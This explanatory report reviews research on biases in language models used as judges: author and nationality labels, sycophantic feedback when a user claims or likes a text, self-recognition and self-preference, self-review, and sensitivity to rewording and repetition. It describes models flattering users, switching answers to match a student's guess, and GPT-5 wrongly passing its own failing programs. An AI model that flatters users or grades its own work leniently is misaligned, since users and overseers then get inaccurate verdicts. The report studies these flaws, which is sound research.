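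AI editing weakens the link between polish and skill, since any student can now have a chatbot polish a poor argument. A judge that relies on polish could be accurate on the TOEFL essays, which date from 2006 and 2007, but badly misjudge essays written at home today. Models' tendency to favor AI-written text would make the error worse. This problem matters less for essays that students write under supervision without AI, where polish is still some evidence of skill.

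## How information about the author or the user changes the verdict

People who ask a chatbot to assess a text often say where it came from. A teacher may say that a weak student wrote the essay, or an author may say "this is my draft". Such facts can improve a verdict on tone. But an essay marked against a fixed rubric deserves the same mark whoever wrote it, so if the mark changes with the author's name, the name has biased it.

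### Separating the label from the text

A source label is a statement, true or false, about who or what wrote a text. To measure its influence, researchers usually show each human and AI text under both a "human" and an "AI" label. If the same text gets different scores under different labels, its quality can't be the reason. Comparing only correctly labelled texts wouldn't isolate the label's effect, because either the human or the AI texts may be better written.

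Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, used this design with ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Each model picked 20 ideas for a story from a list of 200 one-sentence descriptions of events, characters, settings and styles. The models then rated the selections from 1 to 7 on four qualities, including originality and coherence. The prompt described each selection either as the judge's own or as another language model's. These are the average scores:

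| | Labelled as the judge's own | Labelled as another model's |
|---|---|---|
| The judge's own selection | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model's selection | 4.91 | 4.48 |

Across each row, where the true source stays the same, the "own" label raises the score by 0.42 or 0.43 points. Changing the true source but not the label moves the score by at most 0.02 points, as each column shows. On each of the four qualities, the label raises the score by between 0.29 and 0.57 points.

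The rows are nearly identical partly because Chae and colleagues paired selections that the judge had scored almost equally without labels. The result therefore confirms that the matching worked, but it can't show whether models favour their own work when it is unlabelled.

Both labels contributed to the gap in six of the ten models, which scored selections higher when labelled "own" and lower when labelled "another model's" than when unlabelled. For Claude Opus 4.7, the gap came only from higher scores for "own" selections, and for GPT-5.5, it came only from lower scores for "another model's".

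Style can't reveal who made a list of story ideas, because the list contains no prose by the model, but few users would ask a chatbot to judge one. Chae and colleagues therefore repeated the test with full research proposals. The "own" label raised the overall score by 0.20 on a 10-point scale, a much smaller effect than with the lists, and lowered the feasibility score by 0.12.

### "Human" and "AI"

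In *The Human-Authorship Halo*, Haverals and Martin (2026) compared how people and models react to labels on literary texts. The human texts came from an English translation of Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book that retells one trivial incident in 99 styles. GPT-4 wrote its own versions in 30 of these styles. For each pair, 556 people and 13 models chose the passage that better matched the style. The table shows how often they chose the AI passage.

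| | No labels | True labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% |
| Models | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% |

Haverals and Martin measure the bias as the difference between the last two columns, which is 13.7 percentage points for people and 34.3 for models. Without labels, the models chose the AI passages about half the time, so they had no general preference for either source. All 13 models favoured passages labelled as human, and each did so more strongly than people did on average.

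These figures probably overstate the effect of labelling a single essay, because each choice involved two labels, and swapping them helped one passage while hurting the other.

The labels also gave the human side more prestige, since they named Queneau and GPT-4. Haverals and Martin therefore ran two replications with the models. One used the labels "written by an award-winning AI" and "written by a human", and the other used just "AI-authored" and "Human-authored". The bias was similar in size both times, so Queneau's fame doesn't explain it.

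In a second experiment, 14 models judged passages written by all 14, and the bias was 25.8 points. The models also gave reasons, so Haverals and Martin could compare what the same model wrote about the same two passages under true and swapped labels. Swapping the labels reversed the choice in 32.5% of 5,846 comparisons, and the reasons usually changed to fit. Claude Sonnet 4 praised the invented alien words in Queneau's science-fiction version when it was correctly labeled, but called them excessive when it was labeled as AI-written.

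When a model made the same kind of argument under both labels, it switched sides in 30% of cases even for arguments about formal rules, compared with only 9% for arguments about clarity. One of Queneau's exercises bans the letter "e", but GPT-4's attempt used it nine times. In the first experiment, the models chose that attempt 29% of the time when it was labeled AI and 64% when it was labeled human. People chose it less often when it was labeled human (18%) than when it was labeled AI (39%), although only about 30 people judged it under each label. A label may therefore have influenced a verdict even if the explanation sounds sensible.

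Haverals and Martin ran the first experiment between April and June 2025. Chae and colleagues still found label effects in models from spring 2026, but neither study covers the strongest models of late 2026.

Chae and colleagues found that models favoured work labelled as their own, but both labels in that study named an AI, so it can't show how the models would have treated work labelled as human. The result doesn't necessarily conflict with the other study, in which models marked down work labelled as AI.

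### Nationality

Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, tested labels that named a kind of person as the source. Four models, including OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek Reasoner, wrote 4,800 short statements on 24 social and political topics. Each model then rated how far it agreed with every statement, once with no source named and nine times with different sources, giving 192,000 ratings.

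When the prompt named no source, average agreement was above 90% for every pairing of judge and writer. Agreement fell for all four models when the prompt attributed the statements to "a person from China". The drop was largest for DeepSeek, a Chinese model, at about 6% overall and 24% on international politics. In one case, DeepSeek's agreement with a statement in favour of Taiwan's independence was 85% when the statement came from "a person" and 0% when it came from "a person from China". Its stated reason was that a Chinese person should be expected to support the One-China principle, which has no bearing on whether the argument is sound.

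Three of the four models also agreed less with statements labeled as their own, the reverse of what Chae and colleagues found. The effect of an "own" label therefore depends on the task or the model, and a user can't reliably predict it.

The ratings measured agreement with political claims, so they can't show that a nationality would change a mark for style or organisation. They are more relevant to someone who asks a chatbot whether an argument is convincing, because that is closer to asking whether it agrees.

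### Do people react to labels too?

Some experiments have found that naming a human or an AI as the author has no reliable effect on readers' ratings. Todasco and Cesare (2026), in *Know Your Author*, had 254 people each read one of two very short stories, both by Claude. The average rating out of 7 was 4.72 when the label named a human author, 4.52 when it named an AI and 4.37 with no label. These differences are small enough to be due to chance. The label did change how much work people thought had gone into the story. They typically guessed 148 minutes for the human author and 6 for the AI.

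Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, asked people to rate relationship advice written by humans or GPT-4, and varied the true source and the label independently. In the first experiment, with 641 people, the label had no significant effect on any rating. In the second, with 500, every page repeated the label next to an icon of a person or a robot. Advice labelled as human then averaged 3.91 out of 5 for overall quality, compared with 3.60 for advice labelled as AI. The true source made a larger difference, with AI advice averaging 4.05 and human advice 3.46.

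A small penalty for AI labels, which grows when the label is hard to miss, would fit all these results. In both experiments without a significant effect, the AI label still had the lower average, by about 0.15 standard deviations, a difference too small for either experiment to detect reliably. The gap was 0.26 in Festor and colleagues' second experiment, and Haverals and Martin found a bias of 0.28 in people on a comparable scale. But in Todasco and Cesare's study, the stories with no label got the lowest ratings, so there may have been no penalty there.

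The models in Haverals and Martin's study scored 0.70 on the same scale. So a teacher who wants a verdict unaffected by suspicion gains nothing by giving a chatbot the essay and mentioning the suspicion.

### When the user has a stake

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear. Sharma, Tong and colleagues introduced a way to test for it in feedback on texts in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). They asked five chatbots of the time, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, to comment on poems, arguments and solutions to maths problems. They repeated each request with an added sentence, such as "I wrote the poem" or "I really dislike the argument", and had GPT-4 judge whether the new comments were more positive than the original. The feedback was usually more positive when users said they had written or liked the text, and more negative when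 they said they disliked it.

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) still found the effect. They ran the same test on GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, with and without an instruction to put accuracy above agreement. The table shows how often the feedback became more positive, excluding ties.

| The user adds | Normal | With the accuracy instruction |
|---|---|---|
| "I really like…" | 94.7% | 65.2% |
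| "I wrote…" | 79.5% | 64.4% |
| "I did not write…" | 45.6% | 48.0% |
| "I really dislike…" | 2.2% | 7.1% |

A sentence with no effect would score about 50%. Giving an opinion of the text influenced the verdict more than claiming to have written it, and saying "I did not write" the text made little difference. Asking the chatbot to be accurate considerably reduced the extra praise but did much less to reduce the extra criticism, so a user who wants an honest opinion is better off not giving their own.

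The percentages measure how often the feedback became more positive, not by how much, so a slightly warmer opening sentence counts the same as a reversed verdict.

Naveed and Fain also studied how such feedback affects people's writing. They had 198 people draft two emails, one to a shop that had sent the wrong headphones and the other to a property manager about noisy neighbours. Each person got feedback from one of four versions of the model, ranging from one told to be accurate to one told to flatter, and then revised the emails. On a 5-point scale, the emails improved by 0.24 to 0.34 points on average, and their final quality did not differ significantly between the four versions of the model.

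This is weak evidence that flattery is harmless. The emails were short and simple, and an AI graded them. All the participants had written their own drafts, so the experiment also can't show whether the feedback would have been harsher on someone else's email.

Errors are easier to prove in answers to multiple-choice questions, which have correct answers, than in praise for a poem. In *Check My Work?*, Arvin (2025) gave five OpenAI models about 14,000 such questions and sometimes added a student's guess, as in "Is it C?". A correct suggestion raised the accuracy of the smallest model, GPT-4.1-nano, by up to 15 percentage points, and a wrong one lowered it by as much. The larger models were less affected, although GPT-4.1 still switched to an answer the student had mentioned on about 6% of questions. Students who already know the answer therefore get more accurate help than those who don't.

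### Where the tendency comes from

The usual explanation is preference training. People compare two answers and choose the one they prefer, and a "preference model" learns to predict their choices. Developers then train the chatbot to produce answers that the preference model scores highly. If people tend to choose answers that agree with them, this process rewards agreement.

Sharma and colleagues examined whether people prefer answers that agree with the user's beliefs, using 15,000 pairs of answers from an Anthropic dataset. GPT-4 compared each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, and a statistical model estimated how each feature affected people's choices. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer people chose. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage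 points, and truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be preferred.

Later evidence suggests a smaller role for preference training. *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (2024) compared an open model's feedback on 100 poems before and after such training and found that most of the sycophancy was present beforehand and that training increased it only marginally.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, examined three human preference datasets. In Anthropic's dataset, the preferred answer was the more agreeable of the two 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable 24.9% of the time, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The gap was 8.6 points in the second dataset and 1.5 in the third. Agreement was often appropriate, because the user was right.

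In Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers, the gap grew to 23.4 points when users made invalid moral or personal claims. In Community Alignment, which recruited raters from five countries to study differences in values, it was −2.3 points for such claims. Preference data can therefore reward flattery, but how much depends on who the raters are and what they are asked to do. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train models on these datasets, so they can't say how much training would amplify a small preference.

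The researchers also tested two other possible causes of inappropriate agreement. Developers sometimes use an AI judge instead of human raters, and the judge's rubric can reward agreement by accident. When the researchers had Claude write a rubric for "supportiveness", the rubric rewarded answers that "validate their views". They trained a small Llama model with rubrics for 20 values, chosen because they seemed likely to cause this problem. The model agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than when they trained it with rubrics for the opposite values.

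The other cause is information about the user. A one-paragraph profile placed just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 points across 14 models, ranging from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. A chatbot with a memory feature may add such information itself, so a user can bias the verdict without typing anything about themselves.

### Courtesy or deference?

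*Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (Isley, Gaebler and colleagues, 2026) argues that some measures count ordinary courtesy as sycophancy. If a user loves a poem, a chatbot can acknowledge its appeal and still call it seriously flawed. That reply is polite but not sycophantic, because the user's opinion hasn't changed the verdict.

To test the measures, Isley and colleagues took Reddit comments that told someone they were in the wrong in a personal conflict. They had a model rewrite the comments to be more considerate without changing the verdict, which it did in 98% of cases. The rewritten comments scored much higher on a combination of four sycophancy measures, including Sharma and colleagues' test for positive feedback. In an experiment with 200 people, readers preferred the considerate versions, even when they agreed that the person was in the wrong.

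The researchers also measured judgement separately from tone. They described each conflict once in the user's own voice and once in the third person, then compared how much blame the model assigned. A score of 0.5 means the user's involvement made no difference on average, and a higher score means the model favoured the user. GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash scored between 0.47 and 0.50, while Llama 4 Scout, an older open model, scored 0.56. The first three scores are encouraging, but the test concerned moral advice, and the marks a model gives a user's writing may be less stable.

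Some of the feedback behind the 94.7% in Naveed and Fain's test may have been friendlier without being less critical, which weakens that result. Arvin's results aren't affected, because a switch from B to C is a different answer however politely the model phrases it. Users can likewise ask for a mark or a choice as well as comments, which makes a change in judgement easier to tell from a change in tone.

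The order of requests may matter too. When Isley and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 5 to answer more considerately, its score rose from 0.47 to 0.56, which means its judgement moved towards the user. When it answered first and then rephrased its answer, the score was 0.48. Someone who wants gentle feedback may therefore do better to ask for the verdict first and the gentle wording afterwards.

### One paragraph, three owners

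Suppose a user pastes the same paragraph into three new chats with memory turned off. It comes from a bid for a school catering contract and promises to halve food waste without explaining how. Each time, the user asks for a mark out of 10 and the main faults, and changes only the sentence about ownership. The chatbot might give these made-up answers:

| The user adds | Mark | Main faults |
|---|---|---|
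| "This is my draft." | 8 | The last sentence could be stronger |
| Nothing | 6 | The promise to halve waste has no support |
| "This is a rival's draft." | 4 | The promise to halve waste has no support, and the tone is arrogant |

The wording closest to "a rival's draft" in Naveed and Fain's test, "I did not write", barely changed the feedback. But "a rival's draft" also suggests that the user would welcome criticism, so its effect may be closer to that of "I really dislike".

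The paragraph is the same each time, so its quality can't explain the four-point gap between the first mark and the last. The 6 is the best guide of the three because that request gave the chatbot the fewest hints. It may still be too high, since a chatbot could assume that people usually submit their own work. Averaging the 8 and the 4 would be less reliable than using the 6, because labels can raise marks more than they lower them, as they did with Claude Opus 4.7 in Chae and colleagues' test.

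The promise to halve waste is unsupported, and a writer who had asked only about "my draft" would not have heard about it. The complaint about arrogance appeared only when the draft was presented as a rival's. It could be an exaggeration or a real fault that the other answers left out, so it is worth checking with a colleague. Presenting a draft as a rival's can therefore be a good way to find possible faults, but it is not a good way to get a fair mark.

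Marks of 7, 6 and 6 would be little evidence that ownership mattered, since a chatbot's marks can vary that much by chance. Three marks of 8 would suggest that ownership made no difference, but not that the paragraph deserves an 8. If the marks were the same and the first answer was only worded more warmly, the difference would be one of politeness.

If the user really does have a rival's bid to compare with their own, they should paste in both without saying whose is whose.

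## How language models judge their own writing

People often ask a chatbot to compare its own writing with someone else's, for example by asking whether its rewrite of a cover letter is better than the original. Even if the texts are unlabelled, the chatbot might recognise its own style, or favour it without recognising it. Self-recognition is a model's ability to tell its own output from other text, and self-preference is its tendency to rate its own output higher than the quality warrants.

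### Does a model recognise its own text?

A model has no record of what it has written, so it can recognise its own text only from the wording. In 2024, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported that models picked out their own news summaries more often than chance, and that this ability correlated with favouring those summaries. Davidson and colleagues, however, found no consistent ability in a paper from the same year.

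Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thyself?*, tried to resolve the contradiction with ten models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model wrote 100 texts of about 100 words and 100 of about 500 words, including stories, technical explanations and opinion essays. Every model then answered yes or no to whether it had written each text. Only one text in ten was its own, so a model that always answered "no" would have been right 90% of the time. No model beat that, and average accuracy was 82.1% on the short texts and 72.3% on the long ones.

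Most models rarely labeled a text as their own. GPT-5, Grok, DeepSeek and Qwen almost never did, while GLM-4.5 labeled nearly half of all texts as its own. The lowest accuracy on the long texts was 11.4%, so that model must have claimed at least 786 of the 900 texts written by other models.

A model may be able to recognise its own work even if it rarely claims authorship. When only one text in ten is its own and it has only a weak hint of which one, "no" is nearly always the best answer. Bai and colleagues also ran a test without this problem, in which each model had to pick the writer from a list of all ten models. The models were right 10% to 11% of the time, about the same as guessing. At least 94% of their answers named a GPT or Claude model, although these had written only 40% of the texts, and in their explanations the models often associated good writing with those two families. But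 to identify itself in this test, a model also had to know its exact name, and GPT-5 once ruled out "gpt-5" as a model that didn't exist yet.

Part of the disagreement between studies comes from the format of the question. *Cognitive Surgery* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports that models do better when they see two texts and choose the one they wrote than when they judge a single text. With two texts, the model needs no threshold, since it only has to pick the more familiar one. On single texts, the three small models in the study averaged 39%, 49% and 49%, where guessing would give 50%.

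The models' internal states nevertheless differed between their own texts and other people's. When Zhou and colleagues used those differences to steer the answers, the averages rose to 83%, 66% and 88%. This shows that the models contain information about authorship, but the method needed labelled examples of both kinds of text, so it doesn't show that the models can use that information unaided. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) found a similar difference in five chatbots: each was more certain about the next word in its own text than in any other model's. The effect was essentially absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and largest in those with about 70 billion.

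#### The company, but not the model

The best models of late 2026 can nearly always name the company behind a text by Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, far better than any result Bai and colleagues reported. But a model can recognise its company's style without recognising its own. Desai and colleagues found that naming the exact model depends on how long that model has been public. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right version for 64% of the texts by three models released before mid-2025, but for almost none of those by models released in 2026. When it got the version wrong, it tended to name an older model from the same company.

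Language models probably learn the writing styles of different models from text on the web, where a model's output can't appear before the model exists. A new model would therefore tend to attribute its own writing to an older model in the same family. If Claude says it wrote a text, the user can conclude at most that the text resembles the output of Claude models.

Within a conversation, however, the transcript marks which replies are the model's. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026) found that 13 of 25 open-weight models internally mark text in the model's role as their own, whoever wrote it. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) planted an out-of-place word, "bread", in a reply by Claude Opus 4.1, and the model called it an accident. When he also planted the idea of bread in the model's earlier internal activity, it accepted the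 word as intended. Lindsey stresses that such abilities are highly unreliable. They also don't help a model tell who wrote a text that a user pastes in from elsewhere.

### Does it favour its own text?

A model that votes for its own texts most of the time may simply be the better writer. To measure self-preference, a researcher has to compare its votes with those of other judges. Suppose a model's texts compete against those of a rival, with these made-up results:

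| Who votes | Share of comparisons the model's texts win |
|---|---|
| The model itself | 70% |
| Other, unrelated models | 65% |
| People | 60% |

If people's votes are the standard, the model should win 60% of the time. Other models choose its writing 65% of the time, and the extra 5 points reflect a preference that models share. The model chooses its own writing 70% of the time, and only the last 5 points are self-preference. A study that compared the 70% with an even split would report a bias of 20 points, four times the actual figure.

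Gaps this small are also hard to detect. With 100 separate comparisons per group, the difference between 70% and 65% has a margin of error of about 13 points. Reducing that margin to 5 points would take roughly 670 comparisons per group.

#### When the judge is guessing

A model that couldn't answer a question will often struggle to judge other answers to it. If it guesses, it will pick its own wrong answer over a correct one half the time, which looks like a strong bias. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, controlled for this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question:

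self-preference = chance of choosing its own wrong answer − chance of choosing another model's wrong answer

On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Llama 3.3 70B chose its own wrong answers 65% of the time and other models' wrong answers about 42% of the time, a self-preference of 23 points. On a set of maths problems, it chose its own wrong answers 21% of the time and other models' about 25%, so it showed no self-preference.

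Roytburg and colleagues reran the experiments of four earlier studies with this control. It accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference measured, and about half of the results were no longer statistically significant. The most striking change was in the results for Panickssery and colleagues' news summaries. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 chose their own inferior summaries about half the time, but chose other models' inferior summaries 18 to 23 percentage points more often. These models seemed to judge their own work more harshly, at least when GPT-5 decided which summaries were inferior.

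The 89.6% is partly due to how crude the old measure was, since a judge choosing at random would have scored 50% on it. Judges also varied widely around the average, as the 23 points on MMLU show. Asking the judge to reason before voting did not reliably help. Most of the models tested were from 2024 or earlier, so the exact share may not hold for current ones.

#### Marking against a checklist

A list of yes-or-no criteria should leave less room for favouritism than a general choice between two texts. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested this by having 12 models mark their own and one another's work. They measured how often each judge wrongly marked a failed criterion as met. Dividing this rate for the judge's own work by the rate for unrelated models' work gives a ratio of 1 if there is no self-preference.

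In one test, the work was computer programs and the criteria were automatic tests, so there was no doubt about which ones a program had failed. These are the results for four judges:

| Judge | Own failures wrongly passed | Unrelated models' failures wrongly passed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.7% | 16.6% | 1.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 52.3% | 50.9% | 1.0 |
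| Qwen3 235B | 6.3% | 7.6% | 0.8 |

GPT-5 was the most accurate judge overall, but it missed over a third of the failures in its own programs. This may be partly because a strong programmer's mistakes are subtler, but that can't be the whole explanation. When Pombal and colleagues compared GPT-5 with each of three other strong models on tests that both had failed, the ratio was still between 5 and 12.

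GPT-5 could misjudge its own programs even if it didn't prefer them. If it misunderstood a problem when writing a program, it could make the same mistake when marking it. A user would get the same bad verdict whether the cause was a repeated mistake or a preference for the program's style, but hiding the style would remove only the preference.

The ratios were much closer to 1 when the criteria were simple instructions, such as avoiding commas. On medical conversations, GPT-5 gave its own answers about 4.6 extra points out of 100, after adjusting for how generous it was in general, while two Llama models were stricter with their own answers than with other models'. The standard for the medical conversations was a majority vote of five models, so the test would have missed any preference that all models share.

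Pombal and colleagues also asked nine open-weight judges which outputs they had written. For programs that a judge correctly recognised as its own, the ratio was 1.88, compared with 0.72 for those it failed to recognise. On medical answers, the figures were 1.01 and 0.78. This fits the idea that recognition leads to favouritism. But Bai and colleagues found that models take good writing as a clue to authorship, so a judge might instead claim a program as its own because it already thinks the program is correct.

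A majority vote of five judge models cut the ratio for GPT-5's programs from 20 to about 4. More reasoning effort did not reduce self-preference in the two models where Pombal and colleagues tried it.

#### A taste that models share

In 2025 Laurito and colleagues reported a different pattern, which they named "AI–AI bias". Language models chose AI-written descriptions over human-written ones far more often than people did. The researchers had people and five models describe the same products, scientific papers and films, then had the same five models choose between a human description and an AI one. The models chose GPT-4's product descriptions between 77% and 95% of the time, depending on the model, while people chose them 36% of the time.

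These results can also show self-preference, because every model judged its own descriptions and those of the other four. In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, Żatuchin (2026) reanalysed 21,828 of the choices. The table shows how often the AI description won.

| Descriptions of | Its own writer choosing | Other models choosing |
|---|---|---|
| Products | 78.8% | 77.5% |
| Scientific papers | 60.5% | 61.5% |
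| Films | 67.4% | 62.0% |

Across all three sets, models favoured their own descriptions by 1.9 points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6. Żatuchin checked whether chance could produce such a gap by shuffling which model counted as the writer, and 17 of the 120 possible arrangements gave a gap at least as large. The data would very probably have shown a self-preference of 5 points, as in the made-up example, but they can't rule out one of 2 or 3.

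Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and notes that the question is relevant to its business. The analysis uses public data, so others can check it. The five models all date from 2024 or earlier, which is a more important limit.

#### Where the studies agree

All three studies suggest that simply counting a model's votes for itself exaggerates self-preference, and that the bias varies too much to correct with a single number. Żatuchin cites a test of 20 judges on pairs of equally good answers, in which eight favoured their own and nine favoured the other model's.

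The results differ most in the size of the preference, with a ratio of 20 for GPT-5's programs and no detectable preference in the product descriptions. The tasks could explain much of this difference. A model judging its own buggy program can repeat the mistake it made when writing it, whereas two descriptions of the same blender differ mainly in style, and models seem to prefer similar styles. The judges also differed, since GPT-5 is newer than any model in Żatuchin's data.

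For the cover letter, the taste that chatbots share is probably a bigger problem than self-preference. Asking a chatbot from another company would reduce any self-preference, but it may well prefer the AI rewrite for the same reasons as the first. If the letter is for a human employer, a human reader's opinion is better evidence. A second model is more useful for checking a program or a calculation, because it is less likely to repeat the first one's mistake.

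### Can it improve a draft by reviewing it?

Many users ask a chatbot to check and improve its answer. Early work in 2023 suggested that models could improve their answers this way. But later that year, in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang and colleagues found that on problems such as school maths, repeated self-correction often brought no consistent improvement unless the model received good feedback from outside.

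*RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) ran a broader test of 34 models on 1,000 problems, including maths questions, law exam essays and humanities essays. Each problem had a checklist of about ten points, and an answer passed only if GPT-4.1 judged that it met all of them. The models could revise their first answer up to four times. In one version they had to find the faults themselves, and in the other they received a list of the points they had missed.

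| Model | First answer passed | After self-review | After revision with faults listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5% | 31.3% | 94.7% |
| GPT-5 | 27.5% | 29.1% | 79.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 23.4% | 21.8% | 95.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7% | 20.8% | 98.4% |

Self-review changed every model's pass rate by less than 3 points. The scores in the last column are somewhat inflated, because many checklists came from a model answer, so a list of missed points can reveal part of that answer. But they show that the models could fix most faults once told what they were. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 75.8% when it had the full checklist and had to identify the missed points itself. When models received only half of their missed points, they fixed those and still did poorly on the rest.

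#### Checkable answers

When a problem has a single correct answer, a model can check its work, for example by testing whether a solution satisfies the original equation. Claude Sonnet 4 improved its answers to a set of competition maths problems by reviewing them, but gained only 0.8 points on Lee and colleagues' harder collection.

However, models didn't always improve on questions with checkable answers, and they sometimes improved more on open-ended ones. Claude Opus 4.1 gained 7.8 points on law and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 5.0, but both gained little in maths and statistics. GPT-5 showed the reverse pattern. These models all date from 2025, and the strongest models of late 2026 may be better at finding their own mistakes.

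Another advantage of programs is that a model with the right tools can run them. If a test fails, the model can use the error message to work out what to fix. This is closer to the last column of the table than to self-review, so a coding assistant's success at debugging is weak evidence that it could find the flaws in an essay.

#### Prose

With prose, self-review seems to improve the wording more reliably than the content. *What Does LLM Refinement Actually Improve?* (2026) studied literary translations that models, including GPT-5.2, had revised themselves. The revisions mainly made the translations more fluent. Style and terminology improved less, and gains in accuracy were weaker and less consistent. Human evaluators also checked these trends, so the findings don't depend only on models' bias toward polished text.

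Unlike translations, most drafts have no original to compare them with. If a chatbot writes a report containing a wrong figure and is asked to "make this better", it may smooth the wording and leave the figure unchanged. When asked to rate the new version, it may miss the error again and rate the report higher for its smoother wording.

A user can get more from a review by naming what to look for, as Lee and colleagues' checklist did. "List every figure in this report and the source for it" gives the model a definite task with a result the user can check. If a colleague has already found a fault, telling the model about it is likely to help more than asking again for general improvements. Keeping the earlier draft is also worthwhile, because GPT-4.1's results show that a revision can make an answer worse.

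## How wording, order and repetition change the verdict, and how to test a judge

Labels and ownership claims change a verdict by giving the chatbot extra information. A verdict can also change when the user adds no information and only repeats the question, rewords it or swaps the order of two texts being compared. Because the texts stay the same, they can't explain the change.

A tester should measure the effect of repetition first, because the measured effects of wording and order include it. Suppose a chatbot labels 100 emails as polite or rude. When the user repeats the question, 15 labels change, and when the user rewords it, 22 change. About 15 labels would have changed without the rewording, so the rewording accounts for only about 7 of the 22 changes.

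### Asking again

Chatbots usually pick their words partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how much, and at 0 the model always picks the most likely word. Chat apps generally don't let users change this setting. Even at 0, verdicts can vary a little, because tiny rounding differences on the provider's servers can change which word ranks first when two are almost equally likely.

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small, older OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compare a pair of good answers to each of 29 questions 50 times. On average, 13.6% of a model's verdicts on a question differed from its majority verdict. The instability was concentrated in a few questions. GPT-4.1-mini gave the same verdict all 50 times on ten questions, but on eight others more than 20% of its verdicts differed from the majority. At temperature 0, the average share of differing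 verdicts fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

These rates probably overstate what a user would see with a strong model and two texts of clearly different quality, because Yagubyan chose closely matched answers as a stress test. He also shuffled the answers between trials, so their order may have caused some of the changes.

A single verdict matched the majority of 50 verdicts about 87% of the time. The majority of 11 verdicts matched it 95% of the time on average, but for the least stable questions even 50 trials were not enough to reach that level. On those questions, the judge often finds little difference between the two answers. When the same models marked each answer separately out of 10, the average gap between the two answers was 0.19 points for one model and 0.36 for the other, while a single mark had a margin of error of about 1.2 points. A chatbot may name a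 winner even when its own marks are almost equal, so it helps to ask for marks too when comparing two drafts.

### Asking in other words

The largest test of rewording is *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026), which covers 880 items and 25 judges. Each judge received each item four times, twice with each of two wordings of the question (for example, whether a statement was "factually correct" or "accurate"). Bellibatlu and colleagues then subtracted each judge's agreement with itself when the wording stayed the same from its agreement with itself when the wording changed.

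| Question | Possible answers | Agreement lost to rewording |
|---|---|---|
| How coherent is this summary? | 1 to 5 | 18.1 points |
| Is this statement true? | Yes or no | 5.7 points |
| Which response is better? | A or B | 4.5 points |
| Which passage is more relevant? | A or B | 3.4 points |

Graded ratings were affected most, mainly because a five-point scale leaves more room for small changes. When Bellibatlu and colleagues merged the ratings into "high" (4 or 5) and "low" (1 to 3), the loss on coherence fell from 18.1 to 7.4 points. Most changes were a single step, so a move from 4 to 3 after a rewording means very little. Yes-or-no answers look steadier partly because they hide such changes, since a judge can become less confident in a yes without changing its answer.

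Seven of the 25 judges came from one developer, and related models may share weaknesses. After allowing for this, only the losses on coherence and truth were clearly larger than 2 points, the smallest loss that Bellibatlu and colleagues considered important in practice. The study included no OpenAI models and few of the largest models from other companies. No one independently checked that the paired questions meant the same thing.

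Yagubyan's test of rewording was much smaller, with ten questions and two judges. A new wording changed 5 of the 20 majority verdicts, each based on 20 trials. Some of those changes may be due to chance. If a judge prefers one answer 60% of the time, two sets of 20 trials with identical wording will produce opposite majorities about 19% of the time.

#### Why a small loss can hide a large shift

Subtracting the repeat rate is necessary, but the result can look deceptively small. Suppose a judge calls an email polite with probability p under one wording and q under another. Then:

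average agreement on repeats − agreement between wordings = (p − q)²

If p is 0.9 and q is 0.7, two verdicts on the same email match 82% of the time under the first wording and 58% under the second, an average of 70%. When each verdict comes from a different wording, they match 66% of the time. That is only 4 points below the average, although the chance of "polite" fell by 20 points. By the same formula, the 7-point loss in the opening example would correspond to a shift of about 26 points if every email were affected equally.

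A judge that answers almost at random has little agreement to lose, so its loss will always look small. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore excluded results from judges that agreed with themselves on fewer than 90% of repeats. They would have excluded the chatbot in the opening example, which agreed with itself on 85%.

Lowering the temperature can make a judge's verdicts more repeatable but also more dependent on wording. Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, tested the open model Qwen3.6-27B on 40 comparisons with 48 wordings. Two identical requests produced different verdicts 35% of the time at temperature 1 and less than 1% of the time at temperature 0, but their measure of how much the verdict depended on wording was nearly five times as high at 0. If one wording slightly favours the first text and another slightly favours the second, a judge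 with some randomness gives mixed verdicts under both. Without the randomness, it always picks the first text under one wording and the second text under the other. Getting the same verdict three times in a row is therefore no evidence that a reworded request would produce the same verdict.

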